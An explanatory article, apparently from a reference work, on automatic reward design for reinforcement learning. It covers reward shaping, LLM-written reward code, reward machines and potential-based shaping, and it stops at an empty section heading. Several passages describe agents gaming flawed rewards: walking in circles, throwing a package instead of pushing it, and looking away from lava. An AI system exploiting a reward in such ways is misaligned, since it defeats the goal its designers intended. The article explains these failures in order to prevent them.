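# Automatic reward design for reinforcement learning: deriving a reward function from a stated goal

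## Goals, rewards and the reward design problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. A rule called the reward function produces this reward, a number, at every step. The reward is the agent's only information about its task. If the goal is for a robot to carry a cup across a room without spilling, someone has to turn that goal into a formula over positions, angles and speeds, and the agent will learn whatever behavior the formula scores highly.

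Engineers have mostly written such formulas by hand. They train an agent, watch what it does, adjust a term and train again. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported working this way, and 89% rated the rewards they ended up with as sub-optimal. Automatic reward design hands some or all of this work to software. A language model may write the formula, a search may try many formulas, a vision model may score the agent's behaviour against a description, or an algorithm may infer the formula from what a person does.

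### A key, a door and a square

MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds for testing learning algorithms, includes a task that shows all the basic concepts. The task's official description, the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, gives the mission as "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal". The goal is a green square on the far side of a locked door.

The *state* is everything about the world that affects what happens next. Here it consists of the agent's position and heading, the key's location, and whether the door is locked, closed or open. At each step the agent takes an *action*: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick something up, or toggle the object in front of it. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. For example, toggling the locked door opens it if the agent holds the key and does nothing otherwise. The *policy*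 is the agent's learned rule for choosing actions. It is usually a neural network that takes in what the agent can see, here a seven-by-seven window of squares, and outputs a probability for each action. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when the agent reaches the goal square or runs out of steps.

Over an episode the agent collects rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and it learns to maximise their expected discounted sum, the *return*:

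$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At 0.99, a common setting, a reward of 1 a hundred steps away is worth about 0.37. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

Many researchers assume that every goal an agent might have can be expressed as maximising an expected sum of single-number rewards. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) states this assumption under its usual name, the reward hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, a suitable reward function exists for every goal, but it still has to be found.

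### Sparse and dense rewards

MiniGrid's own reward for the key-and-door task is 0 at every step but the last. When the agent reaches the square it receives 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit), so an agent that arrives with half its steps unused gets 0.55. This is a *sparse* reward, one that comes only at rare events such as completion. It is also a faithful one, since the agent cannot earn it without doing the task. (Strictly, the formula adds a preference for speed that the mission line doesn't mention.)

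Learning from this sparse reward can take a long time. An untrained agent moves mostly at random. Until it picks up the key, opens the door and crosses to the square within a single episode, every episode returns 0, and the learning algorithm has no higher-scoring attempt to learn from. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained agents on this task for 3,000 episodes with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and repeated each run with ten random seeds. With the sparse reward alone, the success rate at the end of training was 99.8% on a five-by-five grid but 2.3% on an eight-by-eight grid. Adding hand-written rewards for intermediate progress raised success on the larger grid to 100%.

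A reward given on most steps is *dense*. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) contains one for the same task. The agent receives 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door and 1 for reaching the square. It also gains 0.01 for each step towards the current target and loses 0.01 for each step away from it. An agent trained with this reward learns something from almost every move.

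The agent can also learn the wrong behaviour. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs on the larger grid, a language model wrote a reward that gave 0.02 for every forward move, and the agent learned to walk in circles, succeeding in about 5% of episodes. Fifty forward moves earn 1, as much as the task itself can give, and reaching the square ends the episode, so the agent can collect no more reward. The steps of plus and minus 0.01 are safer because a move away cancels the reward for a move towards the square, so a circle earns roughly nothing. Potential-based shaping generalises this cancellation and leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

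People make the forward-move mistake too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing rewards and found that they typically judged how good each action was in each state individually, whereas learning algorithms maximise the sum of rewards. A reward for moving forward can therefore seem sensible for a single step but favour the wrong behaviour when added up over an episode.

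Dense rewards do not always speed up learning, either. In FourRooms, a MiniGrid navigation task with no key or door, Wang and colleagues got a 27.2% success rate with the sparse reward and 17.7% with their hand-written dense one. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) argue that reward density is a poor guide to a task's difficulty. They define it as the fraction of possible transitions (a state, an action and the state that follows) whose reward exceeds the base reward, usually zero. They took a small maze with 101 transitions, three of them rewarded, and closed off unrewarded transitions one at a time. Density rose slightly with each closure, but a randomly exploring agent found the exit less often.

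They argue that it matters more whether the unavoidable steps go unrewarded. In a cooperative game where agents must block lasers to let each other pass, they added a reward for crossing each laser and delayed it by zero to four time steps. The reward density was the same in every case, but the agents did better the sooner the reward followed the crossing. In the key-and-door task, the unavoidable steps are taking the key and unlocking the door, and the hand-written bonuses of 0.2 and 0.4 reward exactly these steps.

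### Choosing a reward as an optimisation problem

If a faithful reward can be useless for learning and a helpful one can mislead, it is worth asking what makes a reward function good. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, answered that a reward is as good as the behaviour it produces in a particular learner, judged by a separate score. They called that score the fitness function, by analogy with evolution; *success measure* is the plainer name. Ma and colleagues write the resulting *reward design problem* as a tuple of four parts:

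$$P = \langle M, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{A}_M, F \rangle$$

$M$ is the world: its states, actions and dynamics. $\mathcal{R}$ is the space of reward functions under consideration. $\mathcal{A}_M$ is the learning algorithm, which takes a reward function and returns the policy that an agent learns from it in that world. $F$ is the success measure, which gives any policy a score. The problem is to find the $R$ in $\mathcal{R}$ for which $F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))$ is highest. This is a nested optimisation, and it takes a lot of computation because evaluating each candidate reward requires training an agent on it.

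The original version by Singh, Lewis and Barto differs in that it averages the score over a distribution of environments and covers the agent's entire lifetime, including its mistakes while learning. A reward that only speeds up learning therefore counts as better, even if the final policy is the same.

The best reward function in this set-up need not equal the success measure, and in the experiments it did not. In one experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its score goes up by one for each step on which it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to the score, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The experimenters tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so it slightly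 penalised thirst, which the success measure does not. Every reward function that beat the best purely food-based one penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal. If a reward function favoured quenched thirst too strongly, the agent stayed well watered but had too little time to eat.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in a follow-up, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, that the best reward in a search space can never do worse than the success measure used directly as a reward, as long as the space includes that measure. This holds for the true optimum, but a search that estimates scores from a limited number of runs can still settle on a worse reward.

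The best reward also depends on the learner. In the food-and-water world, giving a positive reward for eating and zero otherwise worked very badly, while giving a positive reward for eating and a slightly negative one otherwise worked much better, even though both have the same optimal policies. The small penalties probably make untried actions look better to this learning algorithm, so the agent explores. Booth and colleagues later confirmed in their own experiments that designers can overfit a reward function to one algorithm and its settings, so calling a reward "best" without specifying the learner warrants caution.

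Automatic searches over rewards are older than language models. In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) evolved small reward programs instead of trying every setting. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) reported that evolved rewards beat the best of the 3,240 in the food-and-water world. In *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019) trained up to 1,000 simulated robots on differently weighted versions of a standard reward and kept whichever did best on a plain objective such as distance travelled. On their hardest task, a humanoid body, this method beat tuning the learning algorithm's own settings by 489% with one of two algorithms.

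### When the goal arrives as a sentence

In all of this work, a person supplies the success measure as a formula. Language models made it possible to start from a written instruction. Ma and colleagues' system, Eureka, has a language model write reward code. They add a text description of the task to the problem's input, but still choose between candidate reward functions by the numerical $F$, which does not depend on the text.

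Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, change the score itself. Their version of the problem is

$$P = \langle \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{R}, L, S \rangle$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of possible instructions, $\mathcal{E}$ the set of environments, $\mathcal{R}$ the space of reward functions and $L$ the learning algorithm. The score $S$ takes both a policy and an instruction, and rates how well the behaviour matches the words. For an instruction $I$ and an environment $E$, the aim is the reward function $R$ that maximises $S(L(E, R), I)$.

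One of their tasks shows why the change matters. The instruction is for a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping contact. A humanoid trained with a reward from Eureka threw the package to the target instead, which the ordinary success measure counts as a success even though it violates the instruction. The new score can also be wrong, because in practice a vision-language model (a model that takes in images or video together with text) assigns $S$ based on recordings of the agent, and it can misjudge them.

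### Four things that are easy to confuse

| Term | Meaning | In the key-and-door task |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | What the person who sets the task wants, whether or not any formula captures it | Use the key, open the door, get to the square |
| Success measure | The score that judges a trained policy and decides between candidate rewards | Share of episodes in which the agent reaches the square |
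| Reward function | The rule that gives the agent a number at each step | 0.2 for the key, 0.4 for the door, 1 for the square |
| Learned policy | The rule for choosing actions that training produces | Fetch the key and head for the door, or walk in circles |

A *proxy reward* is a reward function that stands in for the intended goal and may differ from it. The measure of success can also differ from the goal. Faust and colleagues trained a humanoid to stand up, and when they selected the best policy by the benchmark's standard score, the humanoid repeatedly jumped and fell over. When they selected by the height it reached, it rose steadily, but only to just above kneeling.

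A policy can fail under a good reward function and succeed under a flawed one, so its performance is poor evidence of the reward's quality. The sparse reward on the eight-by-eight grid was faithful to the task, but the agents still failed. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) examines rewards that an algorithm learns from human preferences while training a policy. Even when that policy performs well, a new agent trained from scratch on the finished reward may fail to learn the task.

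*Specification gaming*, which many papers call reward hacking, is earning high reward in a way that defeats the intended goal, as the circling agent did. *Reward transfer* is reusing a reward function to train a new policy in a different environment and still achieving the intended goal.

### Three routes from a goal to a reward

One approach is to give a language model the goal in words and the variables that the environment exposes, and have it write code that computes a reward from those variables. For the key-and-door task, they would include the agent's position and whether it is carrying the key. The code takes little compute to run, and a person can read it. The hard part is matching the words of the goal to the variables. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of "keep the object stable", which could mean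 limiting tilt, contact force, visible motion, or some mixture of them.

A vision-language model can compute a reward without variables by scoring how well images or video of the agent match a description of the goal. This requires a camera view and a suitable pretrained model. Lee and colleagues object that large models take a lot of computation to run as fast as simulators produce experience, and that a similarity score alone can be the same for quite different failures. Their system uses code for the reward and a vision-language model to inspect the trained policies.

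The remaining approach is to infer the reward from behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain demonstrations by someone assumed to be pursuing the goal. Related methods use a person's choices between pairs of recordings. Nobody has to put the goal into words, but the method must assume something about how the behaviour relates to the goal, traditionally that the demonstrator is close to optimal. Recordings of a person solving the key-and-door task would show them picking up the key every time, but not whether they wanted the key itself or only what was behind the door.

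## Turning a written goal into a reward program

To write a reward, a language model, like an engineer, has to split the instruction into conditions that a program can check, find a variable in the environment for each condition, and choose a formula and a weight for each. A short example is the instruction "Pick up cube A and lift it up by 0.2 meters" from ManiSkill2, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write rewards for this and other tasks, and printed them next to rewards written by human experts.

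### From an instruction to code

The instruction requires the gripper to be holding the cube and the cube to be 0.2 metres higher than it was. Neither condition can be met until the gripper reaches the cube, so a dense reward also needs a term for approaching it. The experts also required the arm to have nearly stopped moving, which the instruction doesn't mention, presumably so that flinging the cube past the mark doesn't count.

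The model can only use variables that appear in its prompt. Text2Reward describes the environment to GPT-4 as an outline of Python classes, with a comment on each variable. The comments give details such as the unit of the cube's half-size (metres), the range of the gripper's openness (0 to 1), and whether a function returns an object's surface points in the object's own coordinates or the world's. For the lifting task, the outline includes the positions of the gripper and the cube, the speeds of the joints, and a ready-made check for whether the gripper holds an object. Someone who knows the environment writes this outline once and reuses it for other tasks. Eureka instead gives the model the environment's source code.

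The cube's height is measured at its centre, so a cube resting on the table has a height of 0.02 metres, half its width. To rise by 0.2 metres, its centre must reach 0.22 metres.

For the approach, both the experts and GPT-4 (in one of its versions) used 1 − tanh(5*d*), where *d* is the distance in metres from gripper to cube and tanh is a function that climbs from 0 and levels off at 1. The term is 1 at zero distance, 0.54 at ten centimetres, 0.24 at twenty and almost 0 at half a metre. It can never outgrow the other terms, and it changes fastest close to the cube. In simplified notation, the experts' whole function is:

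```
rise = cube_height − 0.02
if rise ≥ 0.2 and every joint speed ≤ 0.2:
    return 2.25
reward = 1 − tanh(5 × distance(gripper, cube))
if gripper holds cube:
    reward = reward + 0.25
    reward = reward + min(rise / 0.2, 1)
return reward
```

The lifting term applies only while the gripper holds the cube, so the robot earns nothing for knocking it into the air. Before success the terms add up to at most 2.25, which is also the reward for success, so finishing never lowers the robot's reward. Finishing doesn't raise it much either, because a robot that holds the cube with its centre at 0.19 metres already gets up to 2.1 per step. After seeing an example reward from another task, GPT-4 wrote a version that gives 5 for success and at most 3 before it.

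According to *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, language models can usually infer that a distance should shrink, but they are less reliable at judging how much reward the shrinking should earn, and an auxiliary term a hundred times larger than the task reward may in effect replace the task. Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, tunes the size of each term separately with Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses a statistical model of past trials to pick the next setting to try. Tuning terms separately should save trials when they are nearly independent, but in the lifting task they aren't, because the robot can't earn the lifting term without grasping.

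Xie and colleagues then run the code and return any error message to GPT-4, repeating this until the code runs. This cut the share of faulty programs from about 10% to nearly zero. They also read through 200 functions that GPT-4 wrote without this feedback. Of the 100 written without an example, 87 ran correctly, as did 90 of the 100 written with one. The most common fault was using a variable that belongs to a different class (6% without an example and 4% with one), followed by syntax or array-shape errors (3% in both) and invented variables (3% and 2%). GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. The count covers only errors that stop the program, not rewards that run but measure the wrong thing.

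### Fixed templates

One way to limit what can go wrong is to let the model choose only numbers. In Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, every reward has the form

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i \, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Each $r_i$ is a *residual*, a quantity that equals zero when a condition holds. If the target height for the robot's body is $\psi$ and its actual height is $h$, the residual is $h - \psi$. The function $n_i$ turns the residual into a penalty that is never negative, and $w_i$ is the penalty's weight. People write the residuals and default weights in advance. GPT-4 sets the targets $\psi_i$ and can switch a term off.

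Yu and colleagues turn a written goal into a reward program in two stages. They first prompt GPT-4 to fill in a form in English, with blanks such as the height of the torso in metres or the direction the robot should face. They then prompt it to translate the completed form into calls to a short list of functions. When they skipped the form and requested code directly, GPT-4 often rewarded an open drawer but left out any reward for moving the hand to the handle. It made the same mistake with a faucet. The form for the robot hand makes this omission much less likely because it begins with a blank for where the palm should go.

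"Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis" tested 17 tasks, nine on a four-legged robot and eight on an arm with a dexterous hand. GPT-4 wrote ten reward programs for each task, and each program was run 50 times. The system solved about 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a baseline in which GPT-4 called ready-made movement skills. Its success rate was significantly higher than the baseline's on 11 tasks and comparable on the rest. The system's templates can also express complex movements. Over four rounds of instructions, a user got the four-legged robot to stand on its hind legs and moonwalk, moving backwards at half a metre per second while its feet swung as if walking forwards.

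The controller in these experiments, however, was a planner rather than a learning agent. It simulates possible sequences of actions, carries out the start of the best one and plans again. A planner with an accurate simulator may work with a reward that a learning agent, starting from random movements, cannot use.

Templates are easy to check because a short program can confirm that every function exists and every number is in range. They can't express anything for which nobody has written a residual. Yu and colleagues note that their design doesn't support rewards that change over time and that each type of robot body needs a new form.

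Xie and colleagues tried an adapted version of the template prompt with reinforcement learning, and it worked on only two of the ManiSkill2 tasks. Part of the trouble was that the templates treat an object as a point, which ignores the shape of something like a swivel chair. To rule out that problem, Xie and colleagues took the experts' rewards, which handle surfaces properly, and deleted every if-statement, leaving plain sums of terms. Agents trained on these sums did about as well at lifting a cube, moving a cube and turning a faucet as agents trained on the rewards GPT-4 wrote without an example, but they failed on three harder tasks. Those tasks evidently needed stages, meaning terms that apply only once an earlier condition holds.

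### Free code

Text2Reward lets GPT-4 write the reward as any Python function, including one with stages. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks from two benchmarks, agents trained on GPT-4's rewards matched or beat agents trained on experts' rewards, both in final success and in learning speed. Xie and colleagues had tuned the learning algorithm's settings for the experts' rewards, so the comparison favored the experts' rewards. They also tested six movements for which no expert reward existed, such as a one-legged robot doing a back flip. They judged success from video, and success rates ranged from 94% to 100% over 100 attempts at each movement.

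A language model that writes a reward program freely can leave out stages that a human expert would include. In a door-opening task, GPT-4's reward omitted the last stage of the experts' reward, in which the door comes to rest. The agents learned faster than with the experts' reward and finished the task in a slightly different way. This looks like an improvement on a learning curve, but whether it is one depends on whether the person wanted the door to stay still.

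A person watching the result can catch such problems. In one task, the robot had to place one cube on another and let go, but it stacked the cubes and kept its grip. GPT-4's first reward gave the robot about 3 per step for holding the cube in the right place, and only about 1 if it let go before the cube was steady. Success gave a reward of 5, but the robot could discover this only by letting go at the right moment. The user, who had seen only the video and the learning curve, wrote that the robot should release the cube, and GPT-4 added a further reward of 5 for an open grip. After two rounds of such comments, the success rate rose from zero to nearly 100% when GPT-4 had started from an example reward, and improved less when it had not.

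Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Auto MC-Reward*, also have GPT-4 write free code, for the video game Minecraft, but they fix what goes in and what comes out. The code receives the distance to the nearest visible block of each type now and one step ago, changes in the agent's inventory, its health and its past locations. It returns two values, one for final outcomes such as success or death and one for progress, and the system uses only their signs:

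$$R = \operatorname{sgn}(\text{sparse}) + 0.1 \cdot \operatorname{sgn}(\text{dense})$$

The model therefore never has to choose a weight, but the reward can't reflect degrees of progress, so a small step towards a tree earns as much as a large one. The code may also store values, such as the last distance to a tree, in a dictionary that persists between steps.

Before any training, GPT-4 follows a second prompt to review the code up to three times, comparing it with the game's rules and with the plan it wrote as comments under the first prompt. After training, it follows a third prompt to read the ends of failed attempts and suggest changes. In the main experiment, the agent had to find diamonds underground, where lava often kills it. It began with a policy that had been trained to imitate recorded play and succeeded 38.9% of the time.

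| Further training with | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The game's sparse reward | 0.5% |
| GPT-4's reward, no review | 35.1% |
| The same with code review | 40.5% |
| The same with failure analysis but no review | 43.1% |
| Both | 45.2% |

Training with unreviewed reward code left the agent slightly worse than no further training. The gain over the starting policy came from checking and revising the code. On an easier task, walking up to a tree on open plains, the full system reached 73.4%, compared with 4.3% for the sparse reward.

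### Reward machines and temporal logic

Between templates and free code there is a way to let the model invent the stages of a task while keeping them in a form that software can inspect. A *reward machine* is a finite automaton, which means a fixed list of stages with rules for moving from one to the next. Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, define it as a tuple

$$\langle U, u_I, \Sigma, \delta, R, F, \mathcal{L} \rangle$$

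$U$ is the set of stages, $u_I$ the one it starts in and $F$ the set of final ones. $\Sigma$ is a list of events. The labelling function $\mathcal{L}$ looks at the environment's state and the agent's action and reports which event has happened. The transition rule $\delta$ gives the next stage for each stage and event, and $R$ gives the reward. For the key-and-door task from the previous section, with the hand-written bonuses quoted there, the machine is:

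| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key yet | Agent picks up the key | Has had the key | 0.2 |
| Has had the key | Agent unlocks the door | Door unlocked | 0.4 |
| Door unlocked | Agent reaches the square | Finished | 1 |

Any other event leaves the stage unchanged and gives no reward. Since no row leads back to an earlier stage, an agent can't collect the first bonus twice by dropping the key and picking it up again.

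A program can check that the final stage in such a table is reachable and that no loop of stages gives a reward. The labelling functions, which connect the words of the goal to the environment's variables, are still ordinary code. But each one answers a yes-or-no question, so a person can test it separately.

In ARM-FM, GPT-4o takes a description and a picture of the task and writes the reward machine, the labelling functions and a sentence describing each stage. A second model criticises the result over several rounds, and a person can approve or correct it. On three long MiniGrid tasks with several objects and doors, agents trained with these machines came close to the maximum reward. The same learning algorithm without a machine made no progress, even with a curiosity bonus, and neither did a language model choosing the actions itself. In a Minecraft-like world that gives a reward only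 for a diamond, the machine's stages for wood, stone and iron enabled an agent to complete the whole sequence consistently. These results are averages over three random seeds. The comparisons are mainly with sparse rewards, so they show that automatically written stages help, but not whether a reward machine works better than free code with the same stages.

*Temporal logic* describes a task as a formula instead of a table, using operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until". The key-and-door task becomes "eventually the agent has the key, and after that eventually the door is open, and after that eventually the agent is on the square". A prohibition takes one line, such as "always not in lava". For tasks that end after finitely many steps, software can translate the formula into an automaton and check whether two requirements contradict each other. A formula is only true or false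 of an episode, so any dense reward has to come from the stages of the automaton or from added terms.

Stages don't always require memory. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o breaks a task into subtasks and writes a function that determines the current subtask from the current state alone. This did well on robot-arm tasks, with success close to 100% on two of the hardest (taking an object out of a hole and setting a peg upright), where the comparison methods, including Text2Reward, stayed under 15%. It would also work for the key and the door, since the state records whether the agent is carrying the key and whether the door is open. But it would not work for "visit the red square, then the blue one", because an agent standing on the blue square is in the same state whether or not it has been to the red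 one.

### Tasks that need memory

Whether a sum of rewards can express every goal, as the reward hypothesis claims, depends on what information the reward can use. Most reinforcement learning uses a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways of specifying a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). They proved that each way can specify tasks that no Markov reward captures.

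A small case shows why. An agent goes back and forth between two rooms, each with a left and a right button. Pressing either button takes it to the other room. The task is to press the same side in both rooms, and it doesn't matter which. Let $x_L$ and $x_R$ be the rewards for the two buttons in the first room, and $y_L$ and $y_R$ those in the second. A policy that always presses $i$ in the first room and $j$ in the second has the return

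$$V_{ij} = \frac{x_i + \gamma y_j}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

Adding up the returns of the two good policies gives the same total as adding up those of the two bad ones:

$$V_{LL} + V_{RR} = V_{LR} + V_{RL}$$

No choice of the four rewards can make both good policies earn more than the bad ones, because the reward scores each button press separately, while the task depends on how the two presses relate.

Abel and colleagues give an example of the same size, with two states, two actions and four policies, in which three policies are acceptable. Any reward that makes those three equally good also makes the fourth equally good. Unlike the button task, their example has a solution if the acceptable policies may differ in return, as long as each earns more than the unacceptable one. Giving the second action a lower reward in both states is then enough.

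A reward machine solves this problem with three stages: no press yet, last press left, and last press right. It gives 1 when a press matches the previous one and 0 otherwise. An agent that always presses left now gets 1 at every step after the first, while one that alternates gets nothing. The reward is Markov again over pairs of room and stage, so ordinary learning algorithms still apply, but the state space is larger. The policy generally needs to know the current stage too, because otherwise the same situation seems to give different rewards at different times. Creus Castanver and colleagues trained single agents on up to ten tasks at once, and agents that received the machine's rewards did worse without a description of the current stage than with one.

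Free code can also have memory. The dictionary in Li and colleagues' system can record which button the agent pressed last, although a program can't list all the dictionary's possible contents as it can list an automaton's stages. The functions shown in Xie and colleagues' paper read only the current state and action, so the limit fully applies to them.

Some tasks that Markov rewards can't express matter little in practice. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes two policies that differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. No Markov reward can rank one above the other, and memory wouldn't help, because both produce the same history. Another way around the limit is to give several reward numbers per step instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some such reward picks out that set, but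 it gives no algorithm for checking the conditions it derives. For single-number rewards, Abel and colleagues provide efficient algorithms that take a finite environment and an explicit task, such as a list of acceptable policies, and either find a suitable Markov reward or report that none exists. Someone who starts from a sentence about a robot has no such list, and has to notice words like "then", "again" or "the same" and supply the memory they require.

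### Errors that run without an exception

GPT-4 also wrote a reward for the cube-lifting task without seeing an example. The code ran but left out the 0.02 metres. Its lifting term penalises any distance between the cube's centre and a height of 0.2 metres, and the bonus for exceeding that height is too small to offset the penalty. The reward is therefore highest when the centre is at 0.20 metres, which is 0.02 metres below the height at which the experts' function registers success.

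Many *binding errors*, mistakes in matching words to variables, are of this kind. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* rates them as the most dangerous errors in reward code, worse than those that cause a crash. Its examples include misread coordinate axes, a local observation treated as the global state, and a time limit mistaken for the natural end of a task.

Li and colleagues' agent kept dying in lava, so GPT-4 added a penalty for lava in the agent's field of view. The intended condition was "no lava nearby", but the penalty depended on what the agent could see rather than on the state of the world. The agent learned to look up or down to keep the lava out of view, which stopped it from exploring properly. The next version of the reward restricted how far the agent could tilt its head, and the agent then turned left or right and continued its search.

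The paper also describes how a wrong name can disable a penalty. If the code checks for "magma" when the game's word is "lava", the penalty never applies, but the program doesn't crash. The paper attributes the difference between 43.1% and 45.2% in the diamond task to mistakes like this one, which the code review can catch.

The description given to the model can also contain mistakes. One prompt from Yu and colleagues calls the same foot "back_left" in the instructions for one function and "rear_left" in those for another.

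Most of these errors show up when someone sets the simulator to a chosen state, changes one thing and compares the rewards. The review calls the original and changed states a counterfactual pair.

| Error | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong axis | The robot earns reward for moving an object sideways instead of up | Raise the object and change nothing else, then move it sideways. Only the first should raise the reward |
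| Missing offset | The robot stops two centimetres short | Compare the cube at 0.20 and 0.22 metres. The second should score higher |
| Local observation read as global state | The code treats a position in the agent's seven-by-seven view as a position on the map | Turn the agent on the spot. Its distance to the goal is the same, so a distance reward should be too |
| Wrong unit | The code passes 90 degrees to a function that expects radians, and the robot turns to about 117 degrees | Put the robot exactly at the target. The penalty should be zero |
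| Time limit read as completion | An agent that does nothing gets the completion bonus | Let an idle agent run out of time |
| Wrong name | A penalty never applies | Place the agent next to the hazard |

These tests take seconds because they need no training. Someone still has to choose which states to compare, and a person who has misunderstood the coordinate system may repeat the mistake in the test. A broader check is to sort complete recordings into successes and failures, using a success detector that shares no code with the reward, and confirm that the reward scores the successes higher.

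Both kinds of test could have missed the lava problem. An agent placed beside visible lava would have received the penalty as intended, and recordings of ordinary play are unlikely to show anyone exploring a mine while staring at the ceiling. That behaviour appeared only after an agent had trained on the reward.

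## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the task

Most dense rewards add terms to a sparse task reward to guide the agent towards completing the task. These terms can also change which behaviour earns the most reward, as they did for the agents that walked in circles or kept lava out of view. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that one kind of added term never does this.

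Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*. It can be any function of the state, such as an estimate of how close the agent is to finishing. Whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, add

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to its reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Every policy that is optimal with this addition is also optimal without it, and vice versa. Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse: for a designer who knows nothing about the dynamics, no other form of added reward is sure to be safe.

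The proof follows the added terms through an episode that visits $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots$$

The first bracket adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the next one subtracts it again. The same happens to every later potential, so after $N$ steps only two terms remain:

$$\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

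If the episode never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then the term with $\gamma^N$ shrinks to nothing. What remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent starts. All policies lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. (For the same reason, behaviour can't reveal which potential a reward contains, which matters for methods that infer rewards from behaviour.)

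The argument also works from any state in the middle of an episode. The expected return for taking action $a$ in state $s$, usually written $Q(s,a)$, becomes $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The subtraction is the same for every action, so the best action doesn't change. Klassen (2016) notes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the same subtraction applies under every policy, not only optimal ones. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best return with the added term therefore also falls 0.05 short without it. This is probably the more useful form of the result, since trained agents are rarely exactly optimal.

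### Picking up and dropping the key

The circling agent in the key-and-door task received 0.02 for every forward move. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that moves forward at every step of a very long episode collects

$$0.02 + 0.02 \times 0.99 + 0.02 \times 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{0.02}{1 - 0.99} = 2$$

That is at least twice the square's reward, so even an agent standing right next to the square earns more by turning away. Walking in a circle also requires turning, which earns no reward, but an agent that alternates between moving and turning still collects about 1.

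Now replace the bonus with a potential of 0.5 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise.

| What happens | Added reward |
|---|---|
| The agent picks up the key | 0.99 × 0.5 − 0 = +0.495 |
| It carries the key for one step | 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.005 |
| It drops the key | 0.99 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| It reaches the square with the key, and the episode ends | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |

An agent that picks up the key and drops it on the next step gains 0.495 and then loses 0.5. Because the loss comes one step later, its discounted value at the pickup is 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. This cancels the gain exactly, so the agent gains no net reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key.

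In the last row, the 0.5 that the agent loses cancels what it received earlier for the key. It is not a penalty for success, even though it comes in the same step as the reward of up to 1 for the square. If the agent carried the key for some time, the deductions of 0.005 have already cancelled part of the key reward, and the discounted total of the added rewards is still exactly zero.

An ordinary bonus can change the task even if the agent receives it only once, as in a reward machine. Wang and colleagues point out that such a bonus can still make the agent prefer one route over another, for example a detour to collect an object the task doesn't require.

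The hand-written reward of +0.01 for each step towards the target and −0.01 for each step away differs from the safe form only in lacking the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, a step forward and a step back earn 0.01 − 0.0099 = 0.0001. An agent that shuttles back and forth forever collects about 0.005 in total, much less than the reward for reaching the goal.

Larger rewards of this kind have led to unwanted behaviour. Klassen quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

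### When an episode ends

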